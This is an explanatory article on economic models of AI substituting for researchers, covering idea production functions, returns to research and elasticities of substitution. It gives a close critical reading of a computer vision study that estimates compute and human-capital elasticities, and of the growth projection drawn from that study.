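# Whether AI can substitute for researchers: models, estimates and the pace of progress

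## How economists model research, and what replacing researchers means

Economists treat research as a kind of production that uses people, equipment and existing knowledge to create new knowledge, such as a design for a denser computer chip or a chess program that plays equally well on a slower machine. Until recently, only people could do the thinking this requires. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of it, and economists, forecasters and AI companies are trying to work out how much of it AI can take over and how much faster knowledge would then grow.

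The idea that machines might speed up their own improvement goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Economists are less certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons the explosion might not happen. New ideas may get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them, or research may run short of some input that intelligence can't replace. Both possibilities can be modelled with standard mathematics.

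### The idea production function

Take Stockfish, a free chess program. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, follow it from 2013 to 2024, a period in which its programmers kept finding ways to get the same strength of play out of less computing. Call the program's efficiency A, and call everything that goes into improving it (programmers, and the computers they test on) research effort, R. The *idea production function* is an equation for how fast A rises:

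dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^θ

The left-hand side is the efficiency gained per year. On the right, δ only sets the scale, and the two exponents are the interesting part.

The exponent θ (theta) describes what past progress does to present progress. If θ is exactly 1, a team of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year, forever. If θ is above 1, the same team goes faster and faster. If θ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the one before, because the easy improvements went first. (θ can be below 1 and still positive. Old discoveries then do help with new ones, just not enough to keep the percentage up.)

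The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. Two programmers working in parallel will sometimes have the same idea, so doubling the team less than doubles the rate of discovery, and λ is below 1. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found the effect fairly strong.

Suppose, for example, that θ is 0.5, λ is 1, and the team currently improves the program by 10% a year. Once the program is four times as efficient, the same team improves it by only 5% a year, and getting back to 10% takes twice as many people. If λ is 0.5 instead, it takes four times as many.

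Since θ and λ both hold progress back, economists often fold them into a single number, the *returns to research*:

r = λ / (1 − θ)

The parameter r is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the example, r is 2 when λ is 1, and 1 when λ is 0.5. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains that a laboratory that doubles its workforce overnight does not immediately double its technology, because today's technology rests on all the effort that people have ever put in. Two hundred people working for a year count as twice the input of a hundred people working for the same time.

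When effort and technology both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. A field where effort grows by 20% a year and technology by 10% therefore has an r of about 0.5. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It gives wrong results whenever the growth rate of effort has recently changed, as it would after a sudden, large increase in AI labour.

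### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995, using A for the productivity of an entire economy. An earlier model by Paul Romer had in effect set both exponents to 1, which implies that a country with twice as many researchers should grow twice as fast. The United States has added researchers for decades, but its growth rate has barely changed. Jones accounted for this by setting θ below 1.

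The best-known evidence for that answer comes from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with progress across industries, products and firms. Its clearest case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a chip. Sustaining that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper reports the same pattern throughout, with research effort rising a lot and the percentage gain per researcher falling sharply.

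Not everyone accepts the reading. One dispute, which the OECD has summarised, is about the yardstick. Bloom and colleagues ask whether a constant number of researchers delivers constant *percentage* growth, and critics doubt that this is the right test of whether ideas are getting harder to find. A team that adds the same absolute amount to crop yields every year has arguably not got worse at finding ideas, yet its percentage growth falls. (In the equation, that team has a θ of 0.)

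The other dispute is about what counts as an idea. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched US patents to census records of every private employer in the country and examined separately how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth. Patents per research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. Within a given firm, the increase in patenting associated with 1% more research spending also rose, from 0.26% to 0.48%. Patents continued to predict growth in firms' sales per worker about as well as before, but the growth left over after accounting for patents fell. Fort and colleagues concede that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas might matter more and be getting harder to find.

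It remains true that steady growth has needed ever more research, but the explanation is in doubt. This matters for AI because a θ estimated from national productivity may combine the difficulty of finding ideas with whatever stops ideas from turning into growth, and AI that eases one won't necessarily ease the other.

### Elasticities, and how far one input can stand in for another

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay put. If 1% more computers raise the rate of discovery by 0.3%, the elasticity of discovery to computers is 0.3. In an equation made of powers, the exponents are the elasticities, so λ and θ are elasticities already. Splitting research effort into capital, K (equipment, which in AI research mostly means computing power, or "compute"), and the human capital of researchers, H, gives two more:

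dA/dt = δ × K^β × H^γ × A^θ

Here β (beta) is the elasticity of discovery to capital and γ (gamma) its elasticity to human capital. Few people have the data to measure them directly, but economists can estimate their relative size from research budgets. A laboratory that spends sensibly keeps buying equipment until the last dollar of equipment adds as much to research as the last dollar of salary. If it does, and if doubling every input doubles research effort, then each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input, as Cunningham and colleagues show. The *capital share*, the part of research spending that goes to equipment and compute, is then β / (β + γ).

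The capital share is small for most research. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), which estimates β and γ for computer vision, puts the share at roughly 4% for US academic research as a whole.

Elasticities of this kind describe what happens when there is slightly more of something. They are a poor guide to what happens when one input grows enormously and the other doesn't, which is the situation if AI labour becomes abundant while laboratories and chips do not. For that one needs the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input takes the place of another. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds everything back. At exactly 1 they sit in between. (Anyone who writes the equation with K^β and H^γ has already assumed that σ between capital and researchers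 is 1.)

The usual formula, with equal weights on capital K and research labour L, is:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Start with one unit of each, so that research effort is also 1. Hold capital fixed and add labour:

| Research labour | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
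| 1,000 times as much | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| Without limit | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The ceiling of 2 follows from the formula, which at σ = 0.5 becomes 1 / (½ + ½/L). Ten units of labour give 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. More labour shrinks the second term towards zero, but the first term, which represents the fixed capital, stays at ½.

The three columns are fairly close in the top row, but two rows down they differ by a factor of more than a hundred. All three values of σ may therefore fit fairly well to data in which labour and capital varied only a little, and such data would do very little to narrow down the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour.

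Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on what happens if AI labour grows and compute doesn't, objects to applying estimates of σ from other industries to AI research. A common starting point is an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Applying that to AI research, with equal weights on labour and compute, would cap progress at about six times today's pace, even with unlimited numbers of superhuman AI researchers. Forethought finds such a low cap implausible. Estimates of σ often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but predictions about AI extrapolate them over several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. And data on factories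 that hire more workers don't show what smarter workers would do.

The point about stretching is surely right, but a formula that nobody has tested over such a range could be too generous as easily as too strict. Evidence from AI research itself would settle the matter, but *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) sets out conflicting intuitions about it. More thought can reduce the computing power that experiments need, because a careful researcher picks better ones and runs them at small scale. But somebody eventually has to test the idea, and the test needs a lot of chips.

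### Three meanings of "AI replaces researchers"

People use the phrase for situations that have rather little in common.

Replacing researchers can mean that compute makes each scientist more productive. All the scientists stay, but they work with far more equipment, and a larger share of the research budget goes to machines. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an earlier example, the Diamond Light Source, a British particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays for research. After it opened, scientists nearby published more than their colleagues elsewhere in the country. In the equation, β goes up, and perhaps γ goes down.

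Replacing researchers can also mean that AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. The tasks left to people then limit how fast research can go. If AI instantly did the work that takes up 80% of a project's hours, the other 20% would still take as long as before, so the project would go only five times faster. Cunningham and colleagues mention research "taste", the sense of what is worth trying, as one thing that AI might lack. An input or task like this, which limits the total because nothing else can replace it, is called a *bottleneck*.

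Or it can mean that AI does all of the tasks. Whitfill and Wu write this down by counting copies. If one AI researcher takes c units of compute to run, then a company's research labour is:

L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is now the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute available for running AI researchers, and A is the quality of the algorithms. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people and has chips enough for 10,000 AI researchers. If better algorithms double A, the same chips run 20,000, and research labour goes from 11,000 to 21,000 without one new hire or one new chip. A now appears on both sides: better algorithms make more researchers, who make better algorithms. Whether that loop speeds up or peters out depends on r and σ. Full automation alone does not guarantee a speed-up, although people often write as if it did. (Nor does the ability to automate mean that anyone has done it.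 Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" once AI can match human researchers at equal cost, and companies might go on employing people well past that point.)

The distinctions matter for growth because people and machines accumulate differently. The pool of possible researchers grows about as slowly as the population. A single company can expand faster for a while by hiring people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. The leading AI companies did this between 2023 and 2025, doubling or tripling their staff each year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. An economy can, however, build more capital out of its own output. Besiroglu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which more equipment makes scientists more productive, their ideas make the economy richer, and a richer economy invests in more equipment. The world's stock of AI chips has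 lately been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

If compute only assists scientists, growth can be permanently faster, but in the standard model it still depends on the slow growth in the number of people. If AI does some of the tasks, research speeds up until the tasks left to humans limit it. Growth stops depending on population only when AI does every task. Economists explore the full consequences of that case in models of economic growth with automated research.

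### Training, experimental and inference compute

Compute has by now appeared both as equipment and as labour. Both are correct, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. AI companies put chips to three uses in research and development. *Training compute* trains the final model, the one that the company releases. *Experimental compute* tests research ideas, which includes all the trial runs that lead nowhere. *Inference compute* runs finished models, and what matters here is the part that runs them as research workers. (Companies also use a great deal of inference compute to answer their customers, which contributes nothing directly to research.)

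Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the other 90% going to experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies look similar. Outsiders know almost nothing about how much compute goes to running AI as research workers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the starting level, so the current share can't be calculated.

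In the production function, experimental compute is capital, while inference compute provides labour. The σ that matters for whether compute will be a bottleneck in AI research is the one between experimental compute and research labour, human or artificial. A company with a fixed stock of chips must also divide them between running AI researchers and running those researchers' experiments.

### Why the estimates measure different things

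Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute experts' disagreement about AI speeding up AI research mainly to weak evidence, with flawed data and flawed models. One problem is that studies use the same symbols for different things. A is the accuracy of an image classifier in one study, *algorithmic efficiency* (the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance) in another, and a country's productivity in a third. Research effort is also hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but they could not build a series that captured all the contributing research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. For computer chess, Erdil and colleagues note, one could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing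 software. In a young field the narrow count grows much faster, so it produces a lower r from the same progress. Often no measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

The kind of data also determines which quantity a study can estimate. Data on published computer vision models, their compute and their authors can be used to estimate β and γ. Wages, chip prices and headcounts at AI companies can be used to estimate σ. Surveys and trials inside companies measure *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises a worker's or a team's output, and converting uplift into any of the other quantities takes further assumptions. A programmer who works four times as fast does not quadruple research effort, because effort also includes compute. Quadrupling effort would not quadruple the speed of progress either, because λ reduces the gain immediately and θ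 reduces it further as the technology improves.

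## Compute and scientists in computer vision research

Computer vision is one of the few fields where outsiders can use public records to estimate β and γ, the elasticities of discovery to compute and to researchers' human capital. Its researchers publish their models, test them on the same sets of images, and often report which chips they trained them on and for how long. Besiroglu and colleagues used these records to estimate an idea production function for deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, in which a program with many layers of adjustable numbers learns from examples. The figures that follow come from their preprint, which they posted in December 2022 and revised a month later. Emery-Xu, in *Publications*, lists a 2024 version in the journal *Research Policy*.

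The models in question label pictures. None of them proposes ideas or designs experiments. Scientists do that, and use deep learning as a tool. The study therefore measures how much compute adds to scientists' work, which is a different matter from AI doing a scientist's job. (The same paper goes on to project US productivity growth if all research came to resemble computer vision, and gets close to a doubling.)

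### The models and their compute

The data began with 46 publications that Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, had gathered to study how far progress in AI depends on computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues added more papers from public archives, took the best model from each, and dropped any whose training and test conditions they could not find. That left 151 models from 2012 to 2021. (The appendix has 148, and the regressions use 136.)

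Each model is tested on one of two benchmarks, which are fixed public tests. In ImageNet, the model must choose the right label for each picture from 1,000 options, and it has 1.28 million pictures to learn from. In MS COCO, which tests object detection, the model must also find the objects in the picture. MS COCO has 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images.

There are two ways to work out how much compute went into training a model. One is to count arithmetic operations. Passing a picture through the network takes a known number of operations, and adjusting the network afterwards takes about twice as many, so the total is about three times the operations in one pass, multiplied by the number of pictures and the number of times training goes through them all. The other is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they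 achieve, which is often about 30%. For example, five chips that can each do 10 trillion operations a second, running for two days at 30% of their top speed, perform about 2.6 × 10^18 operations. Besiroglu and colleagues used several methods and averaged the results. The largest image classification models took about 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest, while for object detection the factor was about 100.

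Both methods count only the compute used in the final training run. They omit the experimental compute used in earlier trial runs, which may well be larger, as it was at OpenAI in 2024. This omission would not bias the estimate of β if experimental compute were always the same multiple of final-run compute, because 1% more of one would then mean 1% more of the other. But the multiple surely varies between projects, which adds noise and makes β look smaller than it is.

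### From accuracy to progress

Accuracy stops at 100% and technology doesn't, so a benchmark score can't serve directly as A, the level of technology. Besiroglu and colleagues connect the two with the logistic formula P = A / (1 + A), where P is accuracy. This makes A the odds of a correct answer. A model that is right 90% of the time has an A of 9, and one that is right 95% of the time has an A of 19. The progress of a new model over a baseline with accuracy P₀ is then:

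g = ln(P / P₀) + ln((1 − P₀) / (1 − P))

The first term is the proportional gain in accuracy and the second is the proportional cut in errors. Raising accuracy from 50% to 55% gives a g of 0.20, while raising it from 90% to 95% gives 0.75 because it halves the errors. For P₀, the researchers took the median accuracy of the models that papers of the time used for comparison.

They give two reasons for the formula. It fits the idea that the hard parts of a problem are getting started and getting the last few cases right. It also implies that errors fall as a power of compute, which is what studies of "scaling laws" find when they train the same kind of network at many sizes. (The derivation in the appendix drops a factor of 1/(1 − θ). That changes the exponent of the power law, but there is still a power law.)

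Scaling laws are also a reason to be suspicious of β, because a team can raise its accuracy by training a bigger network for longer, without having a new idea. Thompson and colleagues estimated that halving the error rate on ImageNet takes roughly 500 times the compute, with a 95% interval from about 130 to 15,000, and that compute alone accounts for 43% of the variation in performance. A time trend, included as a simple proxy for better algorithms, explained another 12%. β therefore partly measures the accuracy gained from bigger training runs, not the knowledge gained from more experiments. That's reasonable if the question is how well scientists do with more equipment, but it makes β a poor guide to how fast algorithmic efficiency would rise, since algorithmic efficiency is measured at a fixed level of performance.

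### One number for a research team

Scientists are harder to measure than compute, which comes in units. The usual measures, such as citation counts and the h-index (the largest number h for which a person has h papers with at least h citations each), are low for young researchers because citations take years to accumulate. This is a problem in computer vision, where many researchers are young. Besiroglu and colleagues instead built their own measure by training a neural network to predict how well a paper would do based on who wrote it.

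They trained it on 49,251 machine learning papers, which did not include the vision papers. For each paper, the network receives the authors' recent publications, citations and h-indices (for up to 20 authors), the ranking of their institutions, five years of those institutions' grant funding, and the number of authors from universities, from governments and from companies. It predicts how many citations the paper will collect in the following years and how prestigious a journal or conference will publish it. In the middle of the network, 15 blocks of layers narrow down to a single unit, which reduces all the information about the authors to one number, the team's human capital. Using only that number and the publication date, the rest of the network predicts each outcome with a linear formula.

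The researchers tested the measure on 4,081 papers that the network had never seen. The measure accounted for more than 55% of the variation in citations and in the standing of the venue, four to five times as much as past publications, past citations or the h-index did. It also worked on 1,230 papers by beginners with at most two earlier papers, where most of the other measures were close to useless. The comparison is slightly unfair because the network uses far more information than an h-index does. But the network also beat the lasso, a standard linear method, when both had the same inputs, with errors at least 40% smaller.

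A team's talent score predicts citations well, but Besiroglu and colleagues concede that they don't know how closely citations are related to merit. An engineer who makes training runs twice as efficient but rarely publishes adds little to the score. The score also partly reflects money, because its inputs include grant funding and institutional ranking. A rich institution can presumably buy more chips as well, which makes it harder for any regression to separate the scientists' contribution from that of the chips.

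### The regressions and the implied capital share

Dividing the idea production function by A and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

ln g = (θ − 1) ln A + γ ln H + β ln K + controls + error

Here g is one model's progress over its baseline, H is the team's human capital and K is the training compute. Nobody can observe A, the stock of knowledge that the team had to build on, but researchers in this field share papers, code and tools so freely that everyone who publishes in the same year has roughly the same stock. The regression therefore uses a separate constant for each year in place of the A term, and β and γ are estimated by comparing models from the same year. If some teams do keep trade secrets, and those teams also have the best scientists, the effect of the secrets is wrongly attributed to human capital. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that this would make their estimate of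 the capital share too low.

The year constants absorb θ, so the study contains no estimate of whether ideas were getting harder to find.

The controls indicate whether a team used extra training data and whether its model was a new version of earlier work. Each regression is run with and without a time trend.

| Benchmark task | Models | β (compute) | γ (human capital) | β / (β + γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
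| Both tasks pooled | 136 | 0.145 | 0.278 | 34% |
| Both tasks pooled, with trend | 136 | 0.176 | 0.298 | 37% |
| Image classification | 96 | 0.111 | 0.246 | 31% |
| Image classification, with trend | 96 | 0.140 | 0.350 | 29% |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.246 | 0.352 | 41% |
| Object detection, with trend | 40 | 0.253 | 0.319 | 44% |

In the pooled estimates, a team with 1% more compute than another makes 0.145% to 0.176% more progress, and a team with 1% more human capital makes 0.278% to 0.298% more. Ten times the compute is associated with only 40% to 50% more progress, and twice as much of both inputs with only 34% to 39% more. The estimates of γ fall within the range of 0.10 to 0.85 found in earlier studies, mostly of patents.

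Compute seems to matter about twice as much in object detection as in image classification, but 40 models is a small sample. A rough 95% interval for the object detection β of 0.246 runs from 0.04 to 0.45. With the trend included, the γ for object detection is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Besiroglu and colleagues prefer the pooled figures because they rest on more data, and they report that a likelihood ratio test favours pooling. That test result is puzzling given their tables. A pooled regression forces both tasks to share one β and one γ, so at best it can fit as well as two separate regressions. Here it fits a good deal worse, with a log-likelihood (higher is better) of −106.6 for the pooled regression without a trend, against a total of −92.1 for the two separate ones. Differences in estimation method might explain some of the gap, but it's possible that the two tasks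 really differ and that the pooled figures describe neither.

The last column of the table gives the capital share implied by the elasticities under the budget argument. A vision laboratory that allocated its budget optimally would spend between 29% and 44% of it on compute, whereas capital shares in US science and engineering range from about 3% to 20%. All six implied shares for vision are significantly above 15%.

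This comparison is between what a perfectly managed vision laboratory would spend and what laboratories in other fields actually spend. Nobody examined the budgets of real vision groups. A university group that can't get more chips at any price will spend less on compute than the formula implies, so the implied share better describes what the group would like to spend than what it does spend.

The unit of human capital is a bigger problem. The budget argument depends on 1% more human capital costing 1% more in salaries, and nothing in the network's training ensures this. A score of 2 need not mean twice as many scientists as a score of 1, or scientists who cost twice as much. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit. If the true amount of human capital is the square of the score, γ halves to 0.139 and the pooled capital share rises from 34% to 51%. If it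 is the square root of the score, γ doubles and the share falls to 21%, about the top of the range for ordinary science. The published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The choice of unit affects the capital share but not the finding that teams with more compute make more progress.

### Testing how well compute replaces scientists

All of this takes for granted that σ between compute and scientists is 1. If the true σ is lower, compute's share of the budget shrinks as compute becomes plentiful relative to scientists, and 29% to 44% is too high. To test this, Besiroglu and colleagues took the general formula, in which σ can have any value, and replaced it with an approximation that is easier to fit. The approximation adds one term to the regression:

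½ × ρ × β × γ × (ln H − ln K)², where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The squared term grows when a team has a lot of one input and little of the other. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the term vanishes. Lopsided teams make less progress than the simple equation predicts if compute and scientists are complements, which makes ρ negative, and more if they are substitutes. The researchers estimated σ on 10,000 random resamplings of their data. The estimates clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly higher for the tasks with the most data.

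The approximation works well when σ is near 1 and the inputs are in roughly their usual proportions, but its error grows quickly outside that region. Suppose σ is 0.5, the two inputs have equal weights, and a laboratory gets ten times the labour with the same capital. Research effort rises to 1.8 times its old level, and the approximation gives 1.6, which is tolerable. With a hundred times the labour, the correct figure is 1.98, but the approximation gives 0.7, which wrongly implies that adding researchers reduced research effort. Compute in the image classification data varies by a factor of 10,000. Over such a wide range, the best-fitting version of the approximation will tend to have too little curvature, which makes σ appear close to 1.

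(The approximation also requires β and γ to add up to 1, and here they add up to less than 0.6. Correcting for this would move σ even closer to 1, so it isn't what produced the result.)

The test is decent evidence that vision teams with a lopsided mix of compute and scientists did not do strikingly badly in the 2010s. It can't measure a σ far from 1, and it would probably miss a ceiling that appears only when one input becomes hugely abundant. σ is much less settled for AI companies, where Whitfill and Wu get 2.58 or −0.10 depending on the model.

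### Outliers and time windows

With so few models, a few outliers could account for the results. Besiroglu and colleagues re-ran the object detection regression with every possible set of three models removed, 9,880 in all. For image classification and the pooled data, they ran a million regressions, each with five models dropped at random. Most of the estimates stayed close to the originals.

The object detection check is more convincing because it includes the three models whose removal weakens the result most. There are about 61 million ways to drop five models out of 96, and a million random draws will probably miss the worst of them. The paper that prompted these checks warned that removing a small, carefully chosen part of a sample can reverse the result.

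The researchers also tried grouping the models into periods of 6 and 18 months instead of a year. The pooled β stays between 0.130 and 0.150 and the pooled γ between 0.207 and 0.294. Across both tasks and all the periods, the implied capital share runs from 28% to 46%, hardly wider than before. The one-year version in this check should match the main pooled result of 0.145 for β and 0.278 for γ, but the table lists 0.132 and 0.245. This difference barely changes the capital share, which comes out at 35% instead of 34%.

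### Who gets the compute, and who reports it

Compute was not randomly assigned to these teams. Laboratories give their largest training runs to ideas they already believe in, and strong scientists join laboratories with more compute. Because good ideas both attract compute and produce progress, the estimated effect of compute includes some of the effect of the ideas. Controlling for human capital reduces this bias only to the extent that good ideas come from people with good records. β is therefore probably too high, while γ could be too high or too low. Whitfill and Wu list a similar circularity among the weaknesses of their own estimates. An event that gave some teams more compute for reasons unrelated to their ideas would help solve this problem. Without one, β measures how results differ between teams with more and less compute, but not how much better a given team would have done with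 more.

The data also include only models whose authors reported enough to work out the compute. Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that authors report this much more often when they used a lot of compute or got an excellent result. Teams with large budgets also have more reason to make their training efficient. Both tendencies would push β up.

They give several reasons to think the bias is small. Leading conferences require or encourage authors to report their hardware. Most teams use the same few software packages, so their efficiency shouldn't differ much, and any remaining differences are tiny next to a 10,000-fold range in compute. Using two methods to work out compute lets them include papers that either method alone would exclude. The skill needed to run a large training job efficiently should also raise the human-capital score, so γ may be too high as well as β, which leaves the bias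 in the capital share unclear.

The point about the 10,000-fold range is good, but the one about conferences is weaker. The reporting checklist they cite dates from 2021, the last year of the data. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues found that many papers gave no details of their compute. So few papers reported it for two other image benchmarks and one speech recognition benchmark that Thompson and colleagues could not analyse them.

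Failed projects are also missing. Researchers seldom publish a model that does worse than existing ones, and when they do, its g is negative and has no logarithm, so it can't be included in the regression without adjustment. Expensive training runs that fail are part of the cost of research, and leaving them out makes compute look more productive than it was.

### From two vision tasks to the rest of science

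ImageNet and MS COCO have plenty of labelled data and a clear score. Much of science has neither. Protein crystal structures, for example, are slow and expensive to produce, and a bigger network may be of little use to someone with few of them to train it on. In the terms of the production function, if data and compute are complements, compute has a lower return where data are scarce. Besiroglu and colleagues say that they would have liked to cover more fields, but that too many papers omit their compute and some tasks have no objective measure of success. (It isn't obvious what the one correct description of a picture would be.)

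Their case for generalising anyway is mostly that deep learning is similar across fields. Nearly all of it uses large networks that learn by the same procedure, and methods that do well on ImageNet have often done well elsewhere. The transformer, a network design that first became standard in translation, appears in their vision data and in leading systems for writing code and for chemistry. In other research, the best network size for a given amount of compute followed nearly the same rule for images, text, mathematics and video. Where data is scarce, they argue, a larger network can partly make up for the shortage, and if the research problem is worth enough money, people will pay for the sensors, simulations and faster measuring equipment that produce more data.

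These are good reasons to expect deep learning to work in other fields, as it already has in biology and chemistry, but weaker reasons to expect the same capital share. In computer vision, the trained network is the finished product, and researchers can test it in a few hours on a computer. A chemist who trains a network to suggest molecules still has to make and test them. The sensors and measuring equipment that would solve the data problem also cost money, as do the people who run them, and the computer vision figures behind the 29% to 44% range include none of that spending.

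## From the vision estimate to a near doubling of productivity growth

US universities spend about 6% of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment and software, far less than the 29% to 44% implied for computer vision. Besiroglu and colleagues use a standard model of economic growth to estimate what would happen if deep learning made all US research as dependent on capital as computer vision. They find that productivity would eventually grow by 2.1% to 2.4% a year, compared with an average of 1.2% between 1948 and 2021.

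The model has so few parameters that anyone can redo the calculation by hand. Doing so shows that most of the increase comes from an assumption that the vision data don't support.

### How capital and ideas feed each other

The model is a version of the one that Charles Jones published in 1995. One part of the economy makes goods and the other makes ideas. Goods come from capital, workers and technology:

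Y = K_Y^α × (A × L_Y)^(1−α)

Y is output, K_Y and L_Y are the capital and workers that make goods, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Ideas come from the idea production function, with the number of research workers, L_R, in place of human capital:

dA/dt = δ × K_R^β × L_R^γ × A^θ

Both sectors use every idea, since one sector's use of an idea doesn't stop the other from using it. Fixed fractions of the country's capital and workers go to research. People save and invest a fixed fraction of output, capital wears out at a fixed rate, and the population grows at a rate n that doesn't depend on the economy.

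In the long run this economy settles into a steady state, in which everything grows at a constant rate. Capital then grows as fast as the output that pays for it. The first equation allows this only if both grow at g + n, where g is the growth rate of technology. For g itself to stay constant, growth in research inputs must exactly make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas:

β(g + n) + γn = (1 − θ)g

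The left-hand side is what additional capital and people contribute, and the right-hand side is the drag from θ. Solving for g gives:

g = n(β + γ) / (1 − β − θ)

Output per person also grows at g.

The β in the denominator comes from a feedback loop. If technology grows one percentage point faster, output and the capital that people buy with it soon do too. Faster capital growth then raises technology growth by a further β/(1 − θ) points, which raises output growth again. If β is 0.206 and θ is 0.5, each extra point of growth adds another 0.41 points, which add another 0.17, and so on, so the loop multiplies growth by a total of 1.7. In ordinary research, where β is tiny, the loop multiplies growth by only 1.05.

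Many things that would help research don't appear in the formula. If people save more, or more of them become researchers, progress speeds up for a while and the country ends up permanently richer, but growth returns to its old rate. A tool that makes every researcher twice as fast without changing the exponents doubles δ, which has the same effect.

### Proposition 1

A change in the exponents has a different effect, which the paper describes in Proposition 1. Suppose a new way of doing research raises β and perhaps lowers γ. If β rises by at least as much as γ falls, and β + θ stays below 1, then technology and the economy both grow permanently faster.

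In the formula for g, the numerator doesn't fall and the denominator gets smaller, so g rises. Research has come to depend less on people, whose number grows at n, and more on capital, which grows at g + n.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be. The algebra in the appendix implies that growth rises as long as γ falls by less than (1 − θ + γ) / (1 − β − θ) times the rise in β. For ordinary research that factor is about 1.9, so γ could fall by nearly twice as much as β rises before growth declined.

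Besiroglu and colleagues cite one sign that capital responds this way. Since deep learning took off, the compute used for milestone AI models has doubled roughly every six months, as one would expect if capital had become more productive in research. A higher β could explain this growth, but so could companies spending heavily because they expect to sell the resulting products.

### The projection by hand

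The projection takes θ as 0.5 and γ as 0.4, which Besiroglu and colleagues chose after reviewing earlier studies. A population growth rate of 1% a year reproduces their results. The only thing it takes from the vision regressions is the capital share, f. Since f = β / (β + γ), the value of β follows:

β = γf / (1 − f)

For the pooled estimate without a trend, f is 34%, so β is 0.4 × 0.34 / 0.66, or 0.206. Growth is then 1% × 0.606 / 0.294, or 2.1% a year. With the trend, f is 37%, β is 0.235 and growth is 2.4%. The table gives the same calculation for the other regressions. Its last column uses the estimated β and γ directly in the formula, instead of only their ratio.

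| Source of the estimate | Capital share | Growth, using only the ratio | Growth, using β and γ directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research, for comparison | 6% | 0.9% | – |
| Image classification | 31% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Image classification, with trend | 29% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Both tasks pooled | 34% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Both tasks pooled, with trend | 37% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Object detection | 41% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
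| Object detection, with trend | 44% | 3.9% | 2.3% |

Besiroglu and colleagues compare the pooled estimate of 2.1% to 2.4% with actual US productivity growth. The estimate is 1.7 to 2 times the average since 1948 and 2.6 to 3 times the 0.8% average since 2000.

These comparisons mix two units. The historical figures are for growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. In the model, A multiplies only labour, so TFP grows at (1 − α)g. If α is about a third, a common value, then 2.1% to 2.4% growth in A would appear in the statistics as TFP growth of 1.4% to 1.6%. That is only 1.2 to 1.3 times the average since 1948.

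Comparing the pooled figures with the 0.9% that the formula gives for ordinary research avoids the problem. They are 2.3 to 2.7 times that rate, a larger increase than the published one. But 0.9% growth in A means TFP growth of 0.6%, only half of what the United States has achieved since 1948. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) offers an explanation for a gap of this kind. US growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years because of rising education, better use of talent and a growing share of effort going into research, and none of these trends can continue forever. If that's right, the historical average is not a steady-state rate, which makes it a poor baseline for a steady-state projection.

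### Small changes in the inputs

The formula is very sensitive to the capital share when β + θ is close to 1. With θ at 0.5 and γ at 0.4, a capital share of 45% gives growth of 4.2% a year, and a share of 50% gives 8%. As the share nears 56%, β nears 0.5 and growth rises without limit. At that point, each extra percentage point of growth leads to enough new capital to add another full point, so growth never reaches a steady rate. The highest of the six vision estimates, 44%, is not far below this limit.

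The growth estimate is therefore much more uncertain than the capital share. Changing only the unit used for human capital can move the pooled share to 51%, which gives growth of almost 10% a year, or to 21%, which gives 1.3%. Statistical tests rule out shares below 15%, but a share of 15% would give growth of just 1.1% a year.

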